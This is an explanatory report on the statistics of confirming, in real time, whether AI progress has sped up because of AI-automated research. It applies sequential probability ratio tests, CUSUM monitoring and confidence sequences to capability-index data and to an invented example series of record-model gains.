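# How long it takes to confirm an AI-driven acceleration while it is under way

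## What confirming an acceleration in real time means

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by testing each new model and plotting its score against its release date. Since late 2024 the best scores have risen along a fairly straight line. If AI progress doubled its pace today, researchers probably couldn't tell from the next model's score. Scores scatter around their trend, only about seven models a year set a new record, and the first few scores after a change look much like the runs of high scores that occur by chance on an unchanged trend. Confirming an acceleration means gathering enough new scores to rule out chance, by a standard set in advance, while the acceleration is still under way.

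The question has become more pressing because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how this could speed up progress. AI systems that get better at research and development (R&D) act as additional researchers, who then build better systems, and the cycle repeats. This loop runs fastest through software, because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. At least four frictions slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Experiments need computing power and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. Some steps also take a long time, such as training a leading model, which can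 last three months or more. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome these frictions, but they call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet defined an "intelligence explosion" precisely. This report uses "AI-driven acceleration" to mean a lasting rise in the pace of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI R&D. Estimates of how steep it could become depend on mathematical models of the loop.

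### Growth rates and the log scale

A growth rate is how much a quantity rises per unit of time, either in absolute terms (points per year) or relative to its current size (doublings per year). A quantity that doubles every four months grows exponentially, following y = y₀ · 2^(t/4), with t in months. On a chart with a linear scale, it looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Wherever the chart ends, the curve seems to have just taken off, although its relative growth rate has never changed.

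A logarithmic scale removes this illusion because equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. The same series becomes the straight line log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/4, whose slope is the growth rate. Growth at a constant rate therefore appears as a straight line, and an acceleration appears as a lasting upward bend. A series can grow fast, even exponentially, without accelerating in this sense.

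### Two measures of AI progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Single benchmarks serve badly for long trends, because good models soon score near 100% on them. The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model m on a benchmark b as

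score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of the model (its ECI), D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all three together from the benchmark results alone, without release dates, so the straight trend over time is not built into the method.

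Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. These values are arbitrary, and only differences between models are meaningful. Ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, so there is no need to take its logarithm, and the slope in points per year can be used directly as a growth rate.

Anyone following the index live sees scores that have measurement error and may later be revised. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is about as wide as three typical gains between record models, which are models that score higher than every earlier one. Old scores also change whenever Epoch AI refits the index. In its data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points above OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but in the September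 2026 edition it is slightly below.

The second measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It grows roughly exponentially, so analysts read it on a log scale. The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months.

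METR's researchers found that doubling time for the faster stretch beginning in 2024, compared with seven months before. Chan and colleagues put the recent figure at about three months. Time horizon estimates are noisier for a single model. For Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025), the METR estimate in Epoch AI's data is 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace METR's researchers found.

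### A jump in level and a change in slope

A series can rise above its old trend through a jump in level or a change in slope. In a jump, one model lands well above the old trend line and its successors improve at the old rate, so the gap stays the same. Only a change in slope is an acceleration, because later gains are larger on average and the gap keeps growing.

A one-off jump and a faster trend can arrive together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves on each of four measures. On three of the measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast. In the lines that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI in September 2026,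 the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By the end of February 2025 the gap was 8.3 points, because the reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6.

A single data point cannot show whether progress has accelerated or only jumped once. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, beat the previous reasoning record by 6.0 points, about three times the average gain since. The next three records added 2.0, 2.4 and less than 0.5 points. Given those later gains, the 6.0 looks like a one-time jump, but an observer in December 2024 could not have known whether gains of that size had become normal.

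### Dating a break and detecting one

Most published statements about past accelerations date the break in hindsight. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the 17 record scores between December 2021 and December 2025, testing 5,000 positions for the bend. The line with the smallest squared error bends on 8 April 2024, where its slope rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Even with 20 months of data from after the break, the 90% interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up factor runs from 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line beat a straight one about 80% of the time on the stricter of two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters.

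Detecting a break as the data arrive is harder. There may be one, two or three points after the change, and the observer does not know whether there has been a change at all. The search for the best date also leaves out the most recent tenth of the dates, on the assumption that no break lies near the edges. This is sensible for a historical study, but those are the dates an observer working in real time needs to check. The observer also tests again with every new model, and each test is another chance to mistake noise for a break.

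For this reason a monitoring rule needs a known false alarm rate, meaning how often it signals a change when there has been none. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress that suddenly doubled its pace, and flagged an acceleration whenever the slope after the estimated bend exceeded the slope before it by a given factor. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the rule caught the change within two to three months. However, it also flagged an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories in which nothing had changed. They call the method ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing could improve it. A signal from such a rule is a reason to look more closely, but confirmation, as used from here on, requires a signal from a rule whose false alarm rate was fixed in advance.

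### Onset, signal, publication and attribution

Discussions of an acceleration often run four dates together. The break of 2024 shows how far apart they can lie.

| Date | Meaning | The break of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The growth rate changes | About April 2024, known only afterwards |
| First statistical signal | A monitoring rule crosses its threshold | No live signal in these studies; the later test by Ho and colleagues found a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2 |
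| Publication | Outsiders can read the result | 2025, when METR's researchers reported a possible acceleration |
| Attribution | Evidence identifies a cause | April 2026, tentatively, by Epoch AI |

The detection delay is the time between onset and signal, and most of the statistical theory covers only this delay. For an AI-driven acceleration, part of the delay would come before any public data exist. Companies use new systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out, and substantial automation could happen without any outside sign. Public scores can reflect the acceleration only once a model is released, and Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score.

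Attribution came two years after the estimated onset, with reservations. Epoch AI notes that several changes happened within the same few months: developers used more computing power to run models, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and released models that write out their reasoning. The fourth measure in its comparison, an index based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted, or because it has too little data from before the reasoning models. The speed-up also appeared mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so it may be narrower than the ECI suggests.

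A capability score could confirm that progress has sped up without showing whether AI systems doing research caused it. To settle that, Chan and colleagues want companies to report indicators such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Much of this evidence exists only inside the companies, as with the evidence on the speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025.

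### The running example

Testing detection methods on the same invented series allows a fair comparison. In this series, a new record model appears every seven weeks, or about 7.4 times a year. Each record adds an average of 2 points before the acceleration begins and 4 points after.

| | Before the onset | After the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain per record model | 2 points | 4 points |
| Standard deviation of a gain | 2 points | 2 points |
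| Time between records | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Growth rate | about 15 points a year | about 30 points a year |

The starting pace is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured for the ECI since September 2024, so the example describes a further doubling after the one in 2024. The seven-week interval is based on The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

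The noise figure of 2 is illustrative, but it is not far from the real spread. Epoch AI's table of reasoning records contains 12 successive gains between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or one every 7.6 weeks on average. The gains average 2.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which falls to about 1.0 without o1's gain of 6.0 points. A figure of 2 is therefore somewhat cautious, and a smaller one would shorten every detection delay calculated from it.

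The example also treats gains as independent draws from a normal distribution, in which about one gain in six would be negative, whereas a record by definition beats its predecessor. Real records arrive irregularly, between 16 and 104 days apart in the same table, and by 1 September 2026 Claude Fable 5 had gone twelve weeks without being overtaken. An acceleration could also bring more frequent records with gains of the usual size, but the example only makes the gains larger. Finally, the pace in the example doubles overnight, although a feedback loop would more plausibly steepen the trend gradually, with no sharp start date.

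Even with a clean doubling of the pace, the first observation is only weak evidence of an acceleration. A typical gain after the onset is 4 points, but at the old pace, gains at least that large occur in about one record in six, or slightly more than once a year.

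## Sequential tests: choosing between two growth rates as data arrive

Suppose an observer knows the date on which AI progress may have changed pace, for example the day a company handed most of its research to AI systems, and must decide only whether growth since then is slow or fast. (An unknown date makes the problem harder and calls for CUSUM monitoring.) In the running example, slow means an average gain of 2 points per record model and fast means 4, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. Several gains together can settle the question, and the observer wants to stop waiting as soon as they do.

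Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule for testing a hypothesis as data arrive. After each observation, the analyst accepts the starting hypothesis, rejects it, or waits for another observation. Statisticians still use his version for two competing hypotheses, the sequential probability ratio test, as the standard for comparing other methods.

### The likelihood ratio

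For each new gain, the analyst works out how probable it is under fast growth and how probable it is under slow growth, and divides the first number by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. With the numbers of the running example it simplifies to

ratio(x) = e^((x − 3)/2)

where x is the gain in points. A gain of 3 points lies halfway between the two hypotheses and has a ratio of 1, so it favours neither. A gain of 4 points has a ratio of 1.65, which is why a single typical gain after the onset is such weak evidence. Because the example treats gains as independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios together as the models come in. Here is an invented series of five gains after an onset:

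| Record model | Gain (points) | Ratio for this gain | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.28 | 9.49 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.72 | 25.8 |

After the fifth model, the whole series is about 26 times as probable under fast growth as under slow growth. The real records from o1 onward slightly favour slow growth. The large gain from o1 alone has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of fast growth, but the three smaller gains that followed bring the product of the ratios below 0.6.

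### Two stopping boundaries

The analyst sets an upper boundary B and a lower boundary A in advance. The analyst declares growth fast if the product reaches B, declares it slow if the product falls to A, and otherwise waits for the next model.

The boundaries follow from the error rates the analyst is willing to accept. Call α the chance of declaring fast growth when growth is slow (the false alarm rate) and β the chance of declaring slow growth when it is fast. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, gives the argument. Take all the possible histories that end at the upper boundary. Each of them is at least B times as probable under fast growth as under slow growth, since that is what reaching B means. Their total probability is 1 − β under fast growth and α under slow growth, so α can be at most (1 − β)/B. The same reasoning at the lower boundary shows that β is at most A(1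 − α). The analyst therefore sets

B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19. The invented series crosses the upper boundary at the fifth model.

This argument doesn't depend on how long the test runs. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the two inequalities also hold for dependent observations, provided the analyst accounts for the dependence correctly when computing the likelihood ratio. Successive gains in capability scores are dependent because they share a score. If Epoch AI's estimate for one model is a point too high, the gain leading up to it is a point too large and the next gain is a point too small.

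### Information per observation and the expected wait

On a log scale the product becomes a sum, and each gain adds (x − 3)/2 to it. If growth is fast, the average addition is 0.5. This average is the information per observation, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. For two normal distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ, it is

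D = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2σ²) = (4 − 2)² / (2 · 2²) = 0.5

If growth is slow, the sum drifts down at the same speed.

The expected length of the test is the distance the sum has to travel divided by its average speed. Wald's equation makes this precise: when the analyst stops by a rule that uses only the data seen so far, the expected sum equals the average step times the expected number of steps. Under fast growth the sum ends near ln 19 = 2.94 in 95% of cases and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so

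E(N) ≈ (0.95 · 2.94 − 0.05 · 2.94) / 0.5 ≈ 5.3

The test needs about five record models. At one every seven weeks, that takes 37 weeks, or roughly nine months.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests with error rates no higher, this test needs the fewest observations on average under both hypotheses. Coad derives the formula again as a lower bound on the expected number of observations for any test with those error rates. In practice the test takes slightly longer than the bound, because models arrive one at a time and the sum usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. With boundaries at 19 and 1/19, the average in the running example is closer to seven models, and the true error rates are nearer 3% than 5%. Moving the boundaries inwards until the error rates are back at 5% lowers the average to about five and a half models.

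The wait is very sensitive to the size of the speed-up, because D, the information per model, grows with its square. If gains rose from 2 points to 3 instead of 4, D would fall to 0.125 and the test would need about 21 models, or nearly three years. Less noise also raises D and shortens the wait. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the actual record gains, a doubling would take about three models to confirm.

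### What the sequential design saves

The traditional alternative is to choose the number of observations in advance and test once at the end. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, compared the two designs for a continuous process with two possible drifts, the limiting case of many small observations. When both error rates are equal, Wald's test saves between 36% and 75% of the observations on average. The saving grows as the analyst demands more certainty, but slowly: a 70% saving requires error rates of about 2 in 10 million. Their formulas give these figures for the running example:

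| Both error rates | Wald's test, average | Fixed-size test | Average wait with Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 models | 2.8 models | 3 months |
| 10% | 3.5 models | 6.6 models | 6 months |
| 5% | 5.3 models | 10.8 models | 9 months |
| 1% | 9.0 models | 21.6 models | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 13.8 models | 38.2 models | 22 months |

These figures leave out the overshoot, which matters most in the top rows. Lowering the error rate from 10% to 5% delays the answer by about three months, and lowering it from 5% to 1% delays it by another six.

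The averages also assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. If the real average gain were 3 points, the sum would have no drift. The analyst would need nearly nine models on average at 5% error rates, and the two verdicts would be equally likely. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that for growth rates between the two hypothesized ones, Wald's test can take longer than a fixed-size test. In the running example this happens at error rates of 0.1%, where Wald's test needs about 48 models on average and the fixed-size test needs 38.

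### Rerunning an ordinary test after every model

Most people who follow AI progress don't use Wald's test. The obvious alternative is to rerun an ordinary significance test whenever a new model comes out. In the running example, that means averaging the gains so far and announcing a change if the average differs from 2 points by more than 1.96 standard errors. Each test has a 5% false alarm rate, but the observer stops at the first significant result, so the false alarm rate of the whole procedure is higher.

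Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out how large this effect is in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), for binomial, normal and exponential data. Their set-up matches the observer's habit: test after each observation, and stop if the result is significant or the maximum sample size is reached. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) simulated their binomial case 10,000 times for each entry and found false alarm rates of about 6% after 10 observations, 17% after 50 and 23% after 100. Yes-or-no data understate the problem at first, because a handful of such outcomes can rarely produce a significant result at all. For normally distributed data, which the running example assumes, Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives higher rates:

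| Tests so far, each at the 5% level | Time in the running example | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 weeks | 5% |
| 5 | 8 months | 14% |
| 10 | 16 months | 19% |
| 20 | 2.7 years | 25% |
| 50 | 6.7 years | 32% |
| 100 | 13 years | 37% |

The table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* agrees with these rates for normal data. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, but the rate here is lower because successive tests share most of their data and tend to give the same result. The rate still rises with more tests, and with unlimited testing a false alarm is certain, because the average gain, measured in standard errors, fluctuates more and more widely as the series grows and eventually passes any fixed threshold.

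Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, since they also look at results while a trial is running. One remedy is to make each test stricter. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe a two-page note in which McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper, showed that ten looks at a level of 1.07% each keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Pocock's figures are 1.58% per look for five looks and 0.75% for twenty. He applied the five-look rule to a lymphoma trial in which the last analysis was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, and he called the apparent advantage of one treatment interesting but inconclusive. Pocock points out that the researcher must decide in advance how many looks there will be, which is a problem here because nobody can say which record model will be the last one worth testing.

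Some statisticians argue that looking at the data more often does not weaken the evidence. In their view, the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence the data provide about the two hypotheses, so a ratio of 26 means the same whether the analyst looked once or five times. They have a fair point about the strength of evidence in a single series, but an organisation that issues public warnings also has to consider how often it would warn wrongly, which depends on when it stops testing.

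### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

An observer who only wants to confirm an acceleration can drop the lower boundary of Wald's test and never declare growth slow. Then β is 0 and the upper boundary becomes 1/α, or 20 for a 5% false alarm rate. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a set of course notes, explains that if growth is in fact slow, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however long the observer keeps looking. In the running example, the expected wait if growth is fast is ln 20 / 0.5, or about six models and ten months, again ignoring overshoot.

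*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, explains the more general idea as a gambler's bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's winnings are called an e-value, and winnings updated after every observation are an e-process. Starting with 1 dollar and multiplying it by the likelihood ratio of each new gain is such a game, because the average ratio under slow growth is exactly 1. The last column of the table of invented gains shows this gambler's money, which reaches $25.80 after the fifth model. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20 is at most one in twenty, so the gambler can check the balance and stop at any time.

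The gambler still has to choose a growth rate to bet on. If the gambler bets on gains of 4 points and the true gain is 3, the logarithm of the money has no upward drift. The money would still reach 20 dollars eventually, but the average wait is infinite, and the observer would have only an even chance of confirming this 50% speed-up within about 28 models, or nearly four years. A bet on 3 points would confirm it after about 24 models on average. If the true gain were 4, that bet would need eight models, compared with six for a bet on 4. Spreading the money over many possible growth rates avoids having to choose one, but confirmation then takes somewhat longer than it would with a bet on the true rate.

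The same idea also applies to confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a 95% confidence sequence as an unlimited series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that the analyst can recalculate the interval after each observation and decide from the data when to stop, while still controlling false alarms. Observers of AI progress could use this to estimate the current pace after every release, with a valid margin of error.

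That guarantee takes more data. For normal data with a known standard deviation, a standard construction gives the interval a half-width of

σ · √( 2(nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²) · ln( √(nρ² + 1)/α ) )

after n observations. The analyst chooses the constant ρ in advance, and it determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. With ρ² = 0.8, that happens at about ten models. Suppose that ten record models after the onset have gained exactly 4 points on average. An ordinary 95% interval for the mean gain would run from 2.8 to 5.2 points, and the confidence sequence gives 2.1 to 5.9, which only just excludes the old pace of 2. The sequence is about 1.5 times as wide, so it needs about 2.4 times as many observations to reach the same precision. It confirms the doubling after ten models, or 16 months, where the gambler who correctly guessed the new rate needed about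 six. Part of the difference arises because the interval also guards against a slowdown.

These calculations treat the old pace and the noise as known, but the observer has to estimate both from a dozen or so earlier gains. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers versions that need much weaker assumptions about the data and estimate the variance as data arrive. Their guarantee is only approximate and relies on large samples, but an observer who wants to confirm an acceleration within a year will have about seven record models.

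## CUSUM monitoring: finding a change whose date is unknown

Wald's test needs a starting date, which nobody can supply for AI progress. A company may hand its research over to AI systems gradually and without announcing it, and the public scores look the same before and after the change. An observer who guesses the date wrong will either include gains from before the change or discard data from after it.

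Quality control engineers faced this problem in factories, where a machine can slip out of adjustment at any time. Their earliest tool was Walter Shewhart's control chart, in which a single measurement outside fixed limits triggers an alarm. The chart ignores earlier measurements, which can lead to unacceptable delays when the change is small (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

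### Page's rule

For each new gain x, the analyst calculates z = (x − 3)/2, the log-likelihood ratio from Wald's test, and updates a running total W, which starts at zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + z_n)

The rule signals a change as soon as W reaches a threshold h.

The floor at zero lets the method work when the date of the change is unknown. At the old pace z averages −0.5, so a total without a floor would fall by about half a unit per record model and be near −10 after 20 models. If the pace then doubled, the total would need about 20 more models to climb back to zero. With the floor, the total never starts below zero, so a long quiet period before the change doesn't delay detection.

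*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) shows that W is also the largest total that any possible starting date would give. Page's rule therefore amounts to starting a new one-sided Wald test with every record model and signalling when any of the tests reaches the threshold. The last time W was zero is an estimate of when the change began.

Here is the rule applied to an invented series, with a threshold of 4.3. The onset comes after the fourth model, but the observer doesn't know this. Models 5 to 9 repeat the five gains used earlier for Wald's test.

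| Record model | Gain (points) | z | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 6.0 | +1.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 3.5 | +0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 5.0 | +1.00 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 2.0 | −0.50 | 2.75 |
| 11 | 4.5 | +0.75 | 3.50 |
| 12 | 3.5 | +0.25 | 3.75 |
| 13 | 5.0 | +1.00 | 4.75 |

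The CUSUM signals a change at model 13, nine models and a little over 14 months after the onset. If an observer had known the onset date and started Wald's test with model 5, the test would have crossed its 5% boundary (ln 20, about 3.0) at model 9.

In the actual data, o1's one-off jump would have raised the CUSUM total to 1.5, and the next three records would have brought it back to zero. But a gain of 11.6 points would cross the threshold by itself, so after an alarm the observer still has to check whether the evidence came from one model or many.

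### Lorden's bound

The threshold determines how often the rule raises a false alarm. Because the monitoring has no end date, a false alarm will come eventually, so the useful measure is the average number of observations before one occurs, called the average run length and written γ. Veeravalli and Banerjee define the false alarm rate as the reciprocal of γ. In the running example, an average of one false alarm in ten years corresponds to a γ of about 74 record models. Even at that rate, the chance of a false alarm is nearly one in ten in any given year and nearly two in three over a decade.

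The delay also needs a definition, since it depends on when the onset falls and on what happened just before. A few lucky gains may have left the total halfway to the threshold, in which case the signal comes quickly. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, took the average delay in the worst case, over all onset dates and all histories up to the onset. For Page's rule, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero. He then proved that when γ is large, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

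ln γ / I

where I is the information per observation, which was 0.5 in the calculations for Wald's test. He also showed that Page's rule reaches this limit as γ grows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start to invent facts in the middle of a text, gives a plain reading of the formula. Each observation after the change supplies I units of evidence on average, the false alarm requirement demands ln γ units, and the quotient is the wait. In that application, each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units, seven times as much as a record model.

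With one false alarm in ten years, detecting the change in the running example takes about nine record models (4.3 / 0.5 = 8.6), or roughly 14 months.

The term ln γ comes from treating CUSUM as many Wald tests, with a new one starting at each observation. If each test has a threshold of ln γ, the chance that it ever signals falsely is at most 1/γ, and Lorden showed that false alarms then come at least γ observations apart on average. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives the equivalent result that a threshold of h leads to an average of at least e^h observations between false alarms.

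The true average time between false alarms can be much longer than the guaranteed minimum. In the running example, a threshold of 4.3 would produce a false alarm only about once in 60 years. Lowering it to about 2.6 brings the average down to the intended ten years and cuts the detection delay to about five and a half models, or nine months. This does not contradict Lorden's bound, which is approximate and becomes accurate for very large γ. Moustakides (1986) proved an exact result in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. For any γ, if the threshold is set so that false alarms come exactly γ observations apart on average, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's. A Shewhart chart with one false alarm in ten years would raise an alarm at any gain above 6.4 points and take nearly nine models to detect the doubling.

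Some statisticians consider Lorden's worst case too pessimistic. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes Pollak's alternative, which averages over the histories before the change and takes the worst case only over onset dates. The limit for large γ is the same, ln γ / I. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all starting dates instead of taking the largest, and under Pollak's definition it can do slightly better than Page's rule. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report a comparison in which Page's rule was faster for changes early in the monitoring and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for late ones. For an observer of AI progress, the choice between these rules matters much less than the amount of information in each record model.

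### What a looser false alarm rate buys

Accepting more false alarms does little to shorten the wait, because the formula depends on γ only through its logarithm. Each halving of the time between false alarms saves ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 record models (about ten weeks).

| Average time between false alarms | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay with exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 models, 6 months | 2.1 models, 3 months |
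| 2 years | 5.4 models, 9 months | 3.0 models, 5 months |
| 5 years | 7.2 models, 12 months | 4.3 models, 7 months |
| 10 years | 8.6 models, 14 months | 5.5 models, 9 months |
| 20 years | 10.0 models, 16 months | 6.8 models, 11 months |
| 100 years | 13.2 models, 21 months | 9.9 models, 16 months |

Accepting one false alarm every five years instead of every ten shortens the delay by about two months. Cutting the formula's delay to half a year would mean accepting a false alarm every year, and few people would act on a warning from such a source. Better measurement helps more. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 points to 1.5 would cut the formula's delay from 14 months to 8, with no extra false alarms.

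Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, instead fixes the delay that the user can tolerate and looks for the rule with the fewest false alarms. If a government needs to detect a doubling within six months, on average, then in the running example even Page's rule with an exact threshold would raise a false alarm about every three and a half years.

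These delays are averages, and individual cases vary a lot. With the threshold of 4.3, the standard deviation of the delay is about five models, or eight months, so a wait of a year and a half would be quite ordinary. As with Wald's test, smaller changes take much longer to detect. In a simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee, the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a related rule that treats the date of the change as random needs around 500 observations after the change to detect it. The doubling in the running example is a shift of one full standard deviation. If the pace rose only from 2 points to 3, a rule set up to detect a rise to 4, with a threshold of 4.3, would need about 30 record models on average, or four years.

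### When the old pace is an estimate

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows the old pace exactly, but in practice the observer estimates it from earlier gains. With twelve earlier gains and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.6 points. If the true old pace is one standard error above the estimate, ordinary gains look slightly too large, and the exact threshold of 2.6 produces a false alarm about every three and a half years instead of every ten. The cautious threshold of 4.3 still produces only about one in ten years, so its wait of nine models, or 14 months, is the better planning figure, even though the exact threshold gives a shorter wait.

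Economists have a separate set of tests that account for this uncertainty. Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975), in *Techniques for Testing the Constancy of Regression Relationships over Time*, forecast each observation from all earlier ones, scale the forecast errors to a common variance, and add them up. If nothing has changed, the errors are independent noise and the sum wanders around zero. If the pace has risen, the errors tend to be positive and the sum climbs until it crosses a boundary line. The line's position depends on the length of the whole data set, so the test works only in hindsight.

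The forecasts also catch up with the new pace, because they include the earlier faster gains. After twelve gains at the old pace, the first faster gain exceeds its forecast by 2 points on average, the seventh by 1.3 points and the thirteenth by 1 point. An analyst who keeps updating the baseline therefore gets less and less evidence from each new model.

*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) shows how to test for a change as the data arrive. It points out that rerunning a test like the one by Brown, Durbin and Evans on every new observation gives a false alarm another chance to occur each time. Instead, the analyst estimates the old pace and the noise once, from a training period, then adds up later deviations from the old pace and compares the sum with a boundary that rises over time. The boundary rises fast enough that, with a long training period, the chance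 of ever crossing it by mistake stays near a chosen level such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This is a stricter guarantee than Page's rule gives, since Page's rule is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

In the simulations, the procedures kept to their intended false alarm rate. How soon they detected a break depended on its size, its timing, and the signal-to-noise ratio.

### Changes long after monitoring began

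The date of the break matters because the sum never resets to zero. It accumulates the noise in every gain since monitoring began, as well as the error in the estimated old pace, which is added once per gain. An error of 0.6 points therefore adds up to 12 points after 20 models. The boundary has to allow for both, so a later acceleration must raise the sum further to cross it.

A common form of the boundary shows the size of the effect. After k models of monitoring, following a training period of m gains with standard deviation σ, the analyst compares the sum with

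1.96 · σ · √m · (1 + k/m)

if only an increase counts and the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With twelve training gains, the boundary starts at 13.6 points and rises by 1.1 points with each record model. At the new pace the sum grows by 2 points per model on average, so it gains only 0.9 points on the boundary each time.

| Onset | Models needed after the onset | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| As monitoring begins | 16 | 2 years |
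| After 10 models of monitoring | 29 | nearly 4 years |
| After 20 models of monitoring | 42 | over 5 years |

These figures follow the average path of the sum and leave out chance variation. The training sample is also far too small for the theory to be accurate, so the figures are only rough. They are still much larger than the nine models that Page's rule needs. That rule starts again whenever its total hits zero, so it takes no longer to detect a late change than an early one.

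Aue and Horváth (2004), in *Delay time in sequential detection of change*, found that the delay of such procedures roughly follows a normal distribution when the training period is long and the change comes soon enough after it. Their procedure weights the sums, and some weights lower the boundary early in monitoring, which helps only if the change comes early. *Delay times of sequential procedures for multiple time series regression models*, by Aue, Horváth and Reimherr, extended the result to series that depend on other series over time. An analyst could use such a model to look for a change in the pace of progress while allowing for changes in computing power.

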